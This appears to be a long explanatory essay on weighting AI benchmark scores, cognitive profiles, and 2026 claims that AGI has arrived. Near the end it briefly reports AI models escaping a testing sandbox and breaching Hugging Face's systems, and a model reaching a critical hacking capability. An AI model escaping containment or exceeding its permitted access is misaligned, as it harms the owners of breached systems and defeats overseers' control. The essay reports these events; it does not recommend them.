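A dominant model is the better choice no matter which faculties matter most, because no set of weights gives it a lower overall score than the other model. When neither model dominates, each scores higher under some set of weights, such as one that puts all the weight on a faculty where that model leads.

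The same problem already arises with benchmarks. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Intelligence Index but had the best score on only four of the index's nine benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects, it had a rating of 1609 against 1678 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it didn't dominate a model that it beat overall. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on scientific tasks at a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it in physics and factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

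### The chance that one model leads on all ten

Suppose two models each have an even chance of leading on each of the ten faculties, with no ties. If the leads are independent, the chance that the first model leads on all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The second model has the same chance, so the chance that either one leads on all ten is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%.

A model that is better at one thing tends to be better at others, so real leads aren't independent. Suppose instead that the differences between the two models follow a bell curve centered on zero, and every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that one model dominates is then 2 in 11, or about 18%.

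To see why, draw eleven independent numbers, X₀ to X₁₀, from the same bell curve, and let the difference on faculty i be

Dᵢ = Xᵢ − X₀

All ten differences share X₀, which contributes half of each difference's variance, so any two have a correlation of 0.5. The first model leads on all ten faculties only if X₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11. The second model leads on all ten if X₀ is the largest, which adds another 1 in 11.

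With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that one model dominates the other would be about 46%. But the high correlations Epoch AI found between benchmarks come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Two leading models released in the same month probably differ less consistently across benchmarks, so one should be less likely to dominate the other.

With a longer list of models, a buyer can at least discard any that another model dominates. Economists call the remaining models the Pareto frontier. Artificial Analysis uses such frontiers to compare models' scores with their cost per task. This works well with two measures because, if the measures were independent, there would be a 50% chance that one of two equally good models dominates the other. But with ten independent faculties and 20 equally able models, a buyer could expect to discard fewer than one.

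### Choosing between crossing profiles

Consider two invented models whose profiles cross. Their z-scores differ on four faculties and are the same on the other six. An organization wants one model to prove theorems and one to handle customers' complaints, and it chooses these weights:

| Faculty | Model A | Model B | Weight for theorems | Weight for complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 2.5 | 1 | 40% | 10% |
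| Problem solving | 2.5 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Metacognition | 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Social cognition | −1 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Both models have an unweighted average of 1 across these four faculties. With the weights for theorems, Model A scores 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2, and Model B scores 1. With the weights for complaints, Model A scores 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.25, and Model B again scores 1. The organization should use Model A for the theorems and Model B for the complaints.

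The weights don't have to be exact. Suppose that social cognition gets a weight of w, reasoning and problem solving share the rest equally, and metacognition gets none. Model A's score is then

2.5 × (1 − w) − w = 2.5 − 3.5w

Model B's score is still 1, so Model A scores higher whenever w is below about 43%. Two managers who would give social cognition weights of 5% and 25% disagree about how much it matters to the job, but both would choose Model A. They would need a better estimate of the weight only if one of them put it above 43% and the other below.

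A weighted average can still hide a serious weakness. With a weight of 30% on social cognition, Model A has the higher average, although it outperforms only about 16% of people on that faculty. For a job that involves upset customers, the organization might require a z-score of at least 0 on social cognition and compare only the models that meet that minimum. For the theorem job, it could accept a lower metacognition score if software checked every proof, because the software would catch the mistakes the model missed.

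### Who should set the weights

The weights for a job depend on both facts and values. Evaluators can study the facts, such as how much complaint handling relies on social cognition. The organization that uses the model should make the value judgments, such as whether insulting a customer is worse than miscalculating a refund, preferably after asking customers. A model's developer shouldn't set the weights, because it could choose ones that favor its own product. The organization should set them before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust them to justify a model it already prefers.

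Public indices can't do this for every user. Artificial Analysis calls its Intelligence Index the most useful summary available, but concedes that it may not apply to every use. In *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the company similarly advises that the best coding agent depends on whether the user's work is mostly answering questions about code, changing it or running commands, and on practical matters such as reliability.

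The Intelligence Index weights recalling facts twice as heavily as not making them up. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it can't recall the answer, was 59%. A company that answers questions about medicines might reverse the two weights, which would make GPT-6.2 Astra less attractive.

### False differences

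A buyer who compares two models on ten faculties has ten chances to find a difference that isn't real. Researchers often test at the 5% level, which means that if two models are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If the models are equal on all ten faculties and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

If the errors in the ten tests tend to go in the same direction, the chance of at least one false difference is lower, but several are more likely to occur together. The average stays at half a false difference per pair of models. Five models make ten pairs and 100 comparisons, which would produce five false differences on average if all the models were equal.

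The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten faculties, evaluators test each at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of any false difference at 5% or less. However, they miss more real differences. If the ordinary test would detect a difference 80% of the time, the stricter test would detect it only about half the time.

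Showing that one model dominates another is harder still, because evaluators need evidence of a lead on all ten faculties. If a model leads on all ten, and each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting the lead, all ten tests will detect it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). So a failure to demonstrate dominance is weak evidence that the model trails on some faculty.

An organization choosing a model for a particular job can avoid most of the risk of false differences by deciding in advance how much weight to give each faculty and comparing only the two weighted totals. This single comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference. The organization can still look through the ten faculties for surprises, as long as it retests any unexpected weakness on new questions before acting on it.

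Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports one such surprise. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest effort setting but only 28.0% at the highest. The extra effort may have made the model perform worse, but the benchmark has only 100 tasks and is one of nine in the index, so the gap could also be chance.

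### Whether faculty scores predict performance on real tasks

Even precise scores and sensible weights are useful only if a faculty score predicts how well a model does the job. Burnell and colleagues expect it to, but leave the evidence to future research.

Morris and colleagues warn that without such evidence, users and policymakers may be unable to tell whether a peak in a cognitive profile will matter in practice. As an alternative, they describe a profile of practical skills such as writing and coding, which users may find easier to interpret. Deciding which skills to include is difficult, since one European database lists about 14,000.

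Some of the best evidence on prediction comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and social cognition, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

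The researchers wrote a scoring guide for each scale, and each scale rates how much a question demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. A question about someone's false belief might get a 4 for social cognition and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

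A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. The researchers estimated it using only questions on which no other demand was higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had included the hardest of these questions 500 times each, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3 because its success rate at each level of demand would have been the same. Like the levels that Prunty and colleagues estimated, these ability estimates don't show where a model ranks among people.

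The researchers trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict its success on individual questions. Each statistical model used a question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers used AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance, to measure how well these predictions separated the questions a language model got right from the ones it got wrong.

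The average was 0.84 for tasks like those in the training data, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The main alternative, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions, also averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on new ones. It needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each model, while the small predictor needed 4 seconds on a laptop chip.

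So the demand ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues contrast their results with an AUROC of 0.5 for a model's average accuracy, but any average would score 0.5 because it predicts the same chance of success for every question. They accept that average accuracy can help to some extent in choosing between models. Their prediction results don't show whether a profile would be more useful for that choice.

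The predictions were also least reliable for reasoning models, which now lead the field. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this mainly to benchmarks that had too few questions hard enough for the best models and didn't cover some combinations of demands. They also found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set, so a profile meant only for prediction might not need 18 dimensions.

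A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* announced. Microsoft's *ADeLe* summarizes that version and reports about 88% accuracy for the method on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure may be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were correct, since the 2025 version reported AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. Even a true accuracy of 88% would need to be compared with a baseline. For GPT-4o, always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time, because the model answered 71% of the 2025 questions correctly.

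The method can also explain why a model's scores differ widely between benchmarks with the same label. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. A buyer who saw only the first score might expect the model to reason well in a job closer to the second benchmark.

### Testing the job itself

An organization that already knows what job it wants done can try the models on that job instead of comparing their profiles. For programming, a public index approximates such a trial. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes it as an equal-weight average of three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total. Agents change the code of open-source projects, carry out tasks at a command line and answer questions about how existing code works. The company tests each model with a particular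 harness and settings.

Gemini 4 Neon's results in November 2026 show why a separate test matters. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index and came third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, it was level with Anthropic's best models at about half the cost:

| Model | Coding Agent Index | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
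| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon does better than the other two on both measures, but only its lower cost is clear. With 322 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so a 1-point lead could be due to chance. Fable also ran at a lower effort setting here than in the overall ranking. Even so, a company that chose by overall rank would have paid more than twice as much for Fable without getting measurably better code.

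The case supports testing models on the job itself, but it doesn't specifically support cognitive profiles, since no one needed a score for reasoning or memory to find the cheaper agent. The weight given to each part of the job also matters. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 3 points lower on the coding index than its predecessor because it fell 14 points on the questions about existing code, where it more often left out key facts. With the three benchmarks weighted equally, its scores on the other two must have risen by a combined 5 points or so. A company that only wanted code changes and command-line work might therefore have been right to upgrade.

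Direct tests go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis has published eight versions of its coding index since May 2026. Between October and November, Carbon's score fell from 59 to 55 and Opus 5.5's from 62 to 58. This was probably because Artificial Analysis replaced one of the index's three benchmarks and updated another. Someone who compared Neon's 59 with Carbon's October score would wrongly conclude that Neon, the newer model, was no better. A direct test also covers only one job, so an organization with 20 jobs would need 20 tests.

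Profiles could be more useful for jobs that have no test yet. An organization could rate a sample of the job's tasks on the scales that Zhou and colleagues developed, estimate each model's chance of success on every task, and choose the model with the higher average. Researchers could test this method on jobs that do have direct tests by counting how often it picks the better model. They would also have to count how often the model with the higher single score is better, because comparing single scores takes much less work. In Zhu's study of work benchmarks, three factors predicted scores only slightly better than one average did, so profiles may improve the choice only slightly.

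## What a profile says about claims of AGI

A cognitive profile could refute a claim that a system is AGI, but couldn't prove it. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind people on even one of the ten faculties clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. But even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

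Keeping up with people on all ten faculties is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so a claim of AGI could still be rejected for other reasons after ten high results. A low result on any one faculty is enough to reject the claim, however high the other nine are.

The framework doesn't define "lagging behind". Its example patterns use the human median as a dividing line, but they describe a system below it only as having significant weaknesses. One way to judge whether the median is a sensible requirement is to ask how many people would meet it.

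### How many people would pass

Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, (1/2)^10 of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be above the median on all ten. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with typical correlations of 0.45 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 1 in 11, by the same reasoning as for the chance that one model leads another on all ten.

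The same assumptions give pass rates for other thresholds:

| Required on every faculty | People who pass if faculties are unrelated | People who pass if faculties correlate at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the 5th percentile | 60% | about 75% |
| Above the median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 600 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1 in 100 quintillion | about 1 in 100,000 |

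About 91% of people would fail a test of human generality that required every result to be at or above the median. The threshold should therefore be lower, unless the comparison isn't with individual people. With a threshold at the 5th percentile, three-quarters of people would pass, but a system that can't plan or can't remember what happened yesterday would still fail.

### One person or the whole population

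One argument for demanding more of an AI system than of a person is that people can specialize. Someone who is bad at reading faces can become an accountant, but a system that did all of a company's jobs would need to reach an ordinary level on everything. If the company used different systems for different jobs, each would need only the strengths its own job required.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a June paper from Google DeepMind about what might follow AGI, uses "AGI" for a system that is "roughly as intelligent as a single human". More concretely, such a system performs at the median human level on "most 'cognitive' tasks". Shane Legg is the last author of both this paper and the March framework.

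"Most" is a much easier requirement than "all ten". With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, the number on which a person beats the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. So 5 people in 11, or 45%, beat the median on at least six faculties, compared with 9% on all ten. A system above the median on nine faculties and at the 2nd percentile on the other could count as AGI under the June definition, but the March framework would rule it out. This comparison is rough, because tasks and faculties aren't the same thing. Genewein and colleagues call their definition informal. It was precise enough for a paper about later stages, but it is too loose to settle whether a particular system is AGI.

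They also compare AI only with today's people, because better technology and education let people do more, which would keep raising the threshold. The March framework has a similar problem. It says participants should have the same tools as the AI system, and it notes that some systems can call on other AI systems. If participants could do that too, the human median would partly measure what AI can do.

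For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues switch the comparison to a group. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

It is also unclear what counts as one AI system. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours on a famous problem about fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Before comparing such a group with one adult, evaluators would have to decide how many agents and how much computing time to allow.

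### Whether an AGI needs all ten faculties

Some faculties are more clearly necessary for AGI than others. A system that can't learn anything new after its release would be useless for many jobs that people learn in a week, so it is hard to see how it could match human generality.

Perception is a more doubtful requirement for general intelligence. A blind person would get the lowest possible score on vision tests and is no less intelligent for it. Burnell and colleagues accept in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each extra one probably helps. The appendix also lists control of a body or robot under generation, so evaluators would have to decide whether a system without a body fails that part. Evaluators should test the senses and outputs a system has and state which ones are missing.

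The authors also think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to AI. For instance, they describe attention as critical when a system has limited cognitive resources. A system with enough computing power to process everything at once might not need to select what to focus on. But a test of attention would measure whether distractions lead the system to wrong answers, and a system that ignored them by some other means would pass. Because the tests score what a system does, it should rarely fail for lacking a human mechanism that AI doesn't need.

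So the necessary condition is reasonable if "lagging" means falling well below the normal human range and evaluators make allowances for missing senses and limbs. If the threshold were the median and evaluators made no allowances, the condition would exclude too much.

### How a system could pass and still fail at work

The other direction is easier to test, because it takes only one plausible case to show that ten good results aren't enough.

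The length of the tests limits what a profile can show. A thousand representative adults can't each spend three months on an exam, so most tasks in a profile would probably last minutes or hours. A system could score above the adult median on all of them and still be unable to run a construction project because its work becomes muddled as its notes accumulate over several weeks.

A system may also have an ability and not use it. For example, it might find its own mistakes whenever a test requires it to, but hand in unchecked work otherwise. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a propensity, which the profile leaves out. The profile also doesn't show whether a system can combine its faculties in every way a job requires, since only two of the ten, problem solving and social cognition, are included to test combinations.

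A model can score highly on a test and still have practical faults. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, was the first to get full marks on ARC-AGI-3, a well-known puzzle benchmark, and that users were complaining of failures. A profile covers far more than one benchmark, but adding more tests would not entirely remove the problem.

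### Other definitions of AGI

A system could meet one definition of AGI and fail another. These are the main ones:

| Standard | What a system has to do | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 framework | not lag on any of ten faculties (necessary, not sufficient) | a sample of educated adults |
| *From AGI to ASI* | reach the median on most cognitive tasks | a single person |
| *Levels of AGI* | perform well (depth) across a wide range of tasks (breadth) | skilled adults |
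| OpenAI's charter | outperform humans at most economically valuable work | people doing that work |
| ARC Prize | acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | people new to the task |

*Levels of AGI*, DeepMind's 2023 paper, separates the depth of a system's abilities from their breadth, which a single score mixes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has great depth and almost no breadth. The June paper takes its definition of AGI from the "Competent" level of this scheme. The March framework can be seen as measuring both depth and breadth, with the percentiles for depth and the ten faculties for breadth.

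OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). A profile can't settle whether a system meets this definition. A system with poor metacognition might still outperform people at most jobs if other software caught its errors, and a system with ten good results might need too much supervision to count as highly autonomous. Tests of paid work, such as OpenAI's own GDPval, would be the natural evidence. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched in September, according to an October article in EconoTimes.

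ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, cares about how efficiently a system learns, so a system gets no credit for having memorized many skills. The first two versions of ARC-AGI used static puzzles. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, uses games, all of which people can solve. A model has to explore each unfamiliar game, work out its rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The scores depend heavily on the harness. Unlike the standard one, the provider's adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The figures below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal:

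| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

On the standard harness, the newer Astra model scored less than 8 points higher than the older one. Changing the harness added about 30 points to the newer model's score and 37 to the older one's.

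ARC Prize uses the benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A score of 100% means only that this test no longer detects a gap, and one may remain. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. ARC-AGI works like a cognitive profile in that a low score is evidence against AGI, while a perfect score leads evaluators to write a harder test rather than conclude that AGI has been reached.

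### Four claims from 2026

In May, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he predicted AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical approach. Because this forecast is about methods and doesn't rest on results for any particular faculty, a profile of a 2026 model could neither confirm nor refute it. A series of profiles would at least show whether the weakest faculties were improving fast enough to meet his timeline.

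OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

OpenAI's evidence covers several faculties. In a demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling errands such as booking a tennis court. OpenAI also says Astra can lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. These tasks test generation (which includes controlling a computer), planning and problem solving. The model also helped improve a result about gaps between prime numbers and set records on scientific and medical tests, which depend on knowledge and reasoning. ARC-AGI-3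 adds evidence about learning.

There was much less evidence about metacognition, attention and social cognition. Even on the faculties that OpenAI covered, most results lacked the kind of human baseline DeepMind asks for. The closest was ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Under the March framework, the evidence fits a system that is far above the median on perhaps six faculties and unmeasured on the rest. This doesn't refute Brockman's claim, but it falls well short of proving it.

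Brockman's remark may not have been a claim that a profile could test. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, passes on a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, takes the remark as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone. A profile can't test that kind of claim, because it depends on how people will look back on 2026.

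The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not "proof of AGI". He suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where software can verify the answers. He is right that success on ARC-AGI is not proof, since even passing tests of all ten faculties would not be sufficient, and ARC-AGI tests only a few.

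Marcus's own prediction has little evidence behind it so far. He hadn't had access to the model and called his view very tentative. He also doesn't say which human ability the model lacks. Open-ended work might fail because of poor planning, memory or self-monitoring, and a profile would help distinguish these causes. Marcus does mention a more concrete test, a 2024 bet with Miles Brundage on ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

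The DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and is led by Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, released its launch essay on 16 September. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

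Of the four claims, this one fits the March framework best. It implies that a few gaps are enough to withhold the label, and it could turn out to be false. However, Constantin's account includes no results for any faculty, and "soon" has no date. To make the claim testable, the institute could say which faculties are now below the human median and give a date by which it expects each to pass that level. Legg also told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI had arrived, which agrees with the essay and contradicts Brockman.

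### Mathematical proofs and the top of the scale

The most striking AI results of 2026 were in mathematics. OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, with a machine-checked proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude.

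A cognitive profile would hardly show these achievements. A system that beat all 1,000 adults in a sample at problem solving would rank at the top whether it had won a regional mathematics contest or proved the Riemann hypothesis. Z-scores wouldn't help either. If evaluators made a test entirely of famous open problems, every person in the sample would score 0, so the standard deviation would be 0 and the system's z-score would be undefined. Evaluators could describe the system's peak ability only by listing the problems it had solved.

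The proofs are also weaker evidence of typical performance than test results are. They show that AI can solve certain very hard problems with a great deal of computing power and, for the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician's help, but not how often it fails on similarly hard problems.

How far the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs count as evidence of AGI depends on which abilities they required besides reasoning. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks they required the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. That is plausible, since nobody finds a long proof by reasoning alone. On this view, the proofs are evidence of high standing on three or four faculties rather than one.

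But the necessary condition concerns the lowest faculty, and a high score in another faculty can't raise it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show whether the system would notice that a colleague was upset. A system this good at mathematics probably scores well on most tests, but AI abilities are more uneven than people's, so it isn't safe to infer that the system is good at any particular other faculty.

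### Google as the author of the test

Google sells AI models, and its researchers wrote a framework for measuring how close those models are to AGI. They chose the ten faculties, the human sample and the example thresholds. A company's interests probably affect such choices at least sometimes.

A company may attract investors and staff by saying AGI is near, but it may avoid regulation by saying AGI is far off, which can also deny a rival the credit for getting there first. Legg's comment that it was too early to declare AGI came 13 days after Brockman's claim. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft included a contractual trigger tied to AGI, so money has depended directly on the use of the term.

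Burnell and colleagues propose two safeguards, private questions and an independent audit of both tasks and results. GPT-6 Astra shows why they matter. ARC Prize published both of its scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and explained the two harnesses. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. If only OpenAI had run the test, readers might never have seen the lower score. Independent testers make mistakes too. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, but outsiders could see the revisions.

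An audit doesn't cover the design of the framework. An auditor can confirm that a system scores at the 60th percentile on social cognition, but not that adults with a high-school education are the right comparison group. If Google had chosen skilled professionals instead, its models would look weaker on many of the same tests.

There are still some reasons to trust the design. The faculties come from decades of research unrelated to Google's products, and requiring all ten makes it hard for any company to claim success. Google also hasn't used the framework to make claims about its own models. The objection would be more serious if Google published a flattering profile with thresholds it picked after seeing the results. An outside body could prevent that by fixing the thresholds, the harness and the computing budget in advance.

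The same caution applies to the DeepMind Institute's essays. The institute states that they reflect their authors' ideas and aren't Google's official view, but senior people at Google and Google DeepMind direct the institute, and its front page includes the phrase "as we near AGI".

### What a human yardstick misses

Another objection is that the abilities that matter most in AI may be ones that people don't have. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital systems have and that grow with computing power. An AI system can take in several books in seconds. Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and run as many copies as their hardware allows. The copies can share what each learns far faster than people teach one another.

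None of these is among the ten faculties. Two systems could both score at the 60th percentile in every faculty, even though one runs as a single copy on a supercomputer and the other runs as a million copies that pool their experience every night. A reader couldn't tell from the profiles alone that the first is about as useful as one fairly capable employee, while the second could replace the staff of a large industry.

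Burnell and colleagues accept part of this. They expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list and want later versions of it to include those abilities. Evaluators could also publish a system's response speed, the number of copies and the cost of running them next to its profile.

But adding such things to the definition of AGI would be a mistake. The term is about whether a system can match the range of human abilities, so humans are the right standard. Comparing systems with humans is also useful in practice, since people designed jobs, schools and laws around what humans can do. The objection does hold against using profiles to measure how much a system will change the world or how dangerous it is.

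### Why effects can come before AGI

A system can do harm without being good at all ten faculties. It needs only those that the particular harm requires, and people can supply some of them.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. This means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This kind of hacking draws heavily on problem solving, planning and knowledge of software, so a poor score on reading facial expressions would hardly limit a model's ability to do it. If an attack also required someone to trick an employee over the phone, a human criminal could make the call.

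Human help isn't always necessary. Before anyone at OpenAI had welcomed the AGI era, models the company was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fried also recalls that OpenAI disclosed the incident in July.

Large economic effects may not require better models either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of 4 a year. After n years, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost

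cost = $1 billion / 4^n

This comes to about $244,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few laboratories can afford now, such as a search for a major mathematical proof. The system's profile would stay the same throughout. The authors call this prospect "cognitive industrialization" and consider some degree of it highly plausible even if the best models stop improving.

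The estimate assumes that recent trends continue for a decade, which they may not. Genewein and colleagues also point out that tasks that still require people could become bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of a hospital's work almost instantly, but the remaining tenth, reassuring frightened patients, still required people, the hospital could treat at most ten times as many patients with the same staff. Weak faculties therefore limit how far AI can transform some kinds of work, though a tenfold increase would still be an enormous change.

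Bauschard makes a similar point about schools. A system can undermine the assumptions behind homework and exams without satisfying every definition of AGI, so teachers can't wait for philosophers to agree on one.

The same is true of safety rules. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for extra testing and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It could do so because its threshold concerned those abilities directly. Under a rule that applied only to AGI, the company would have had to settle Brockman's question first.
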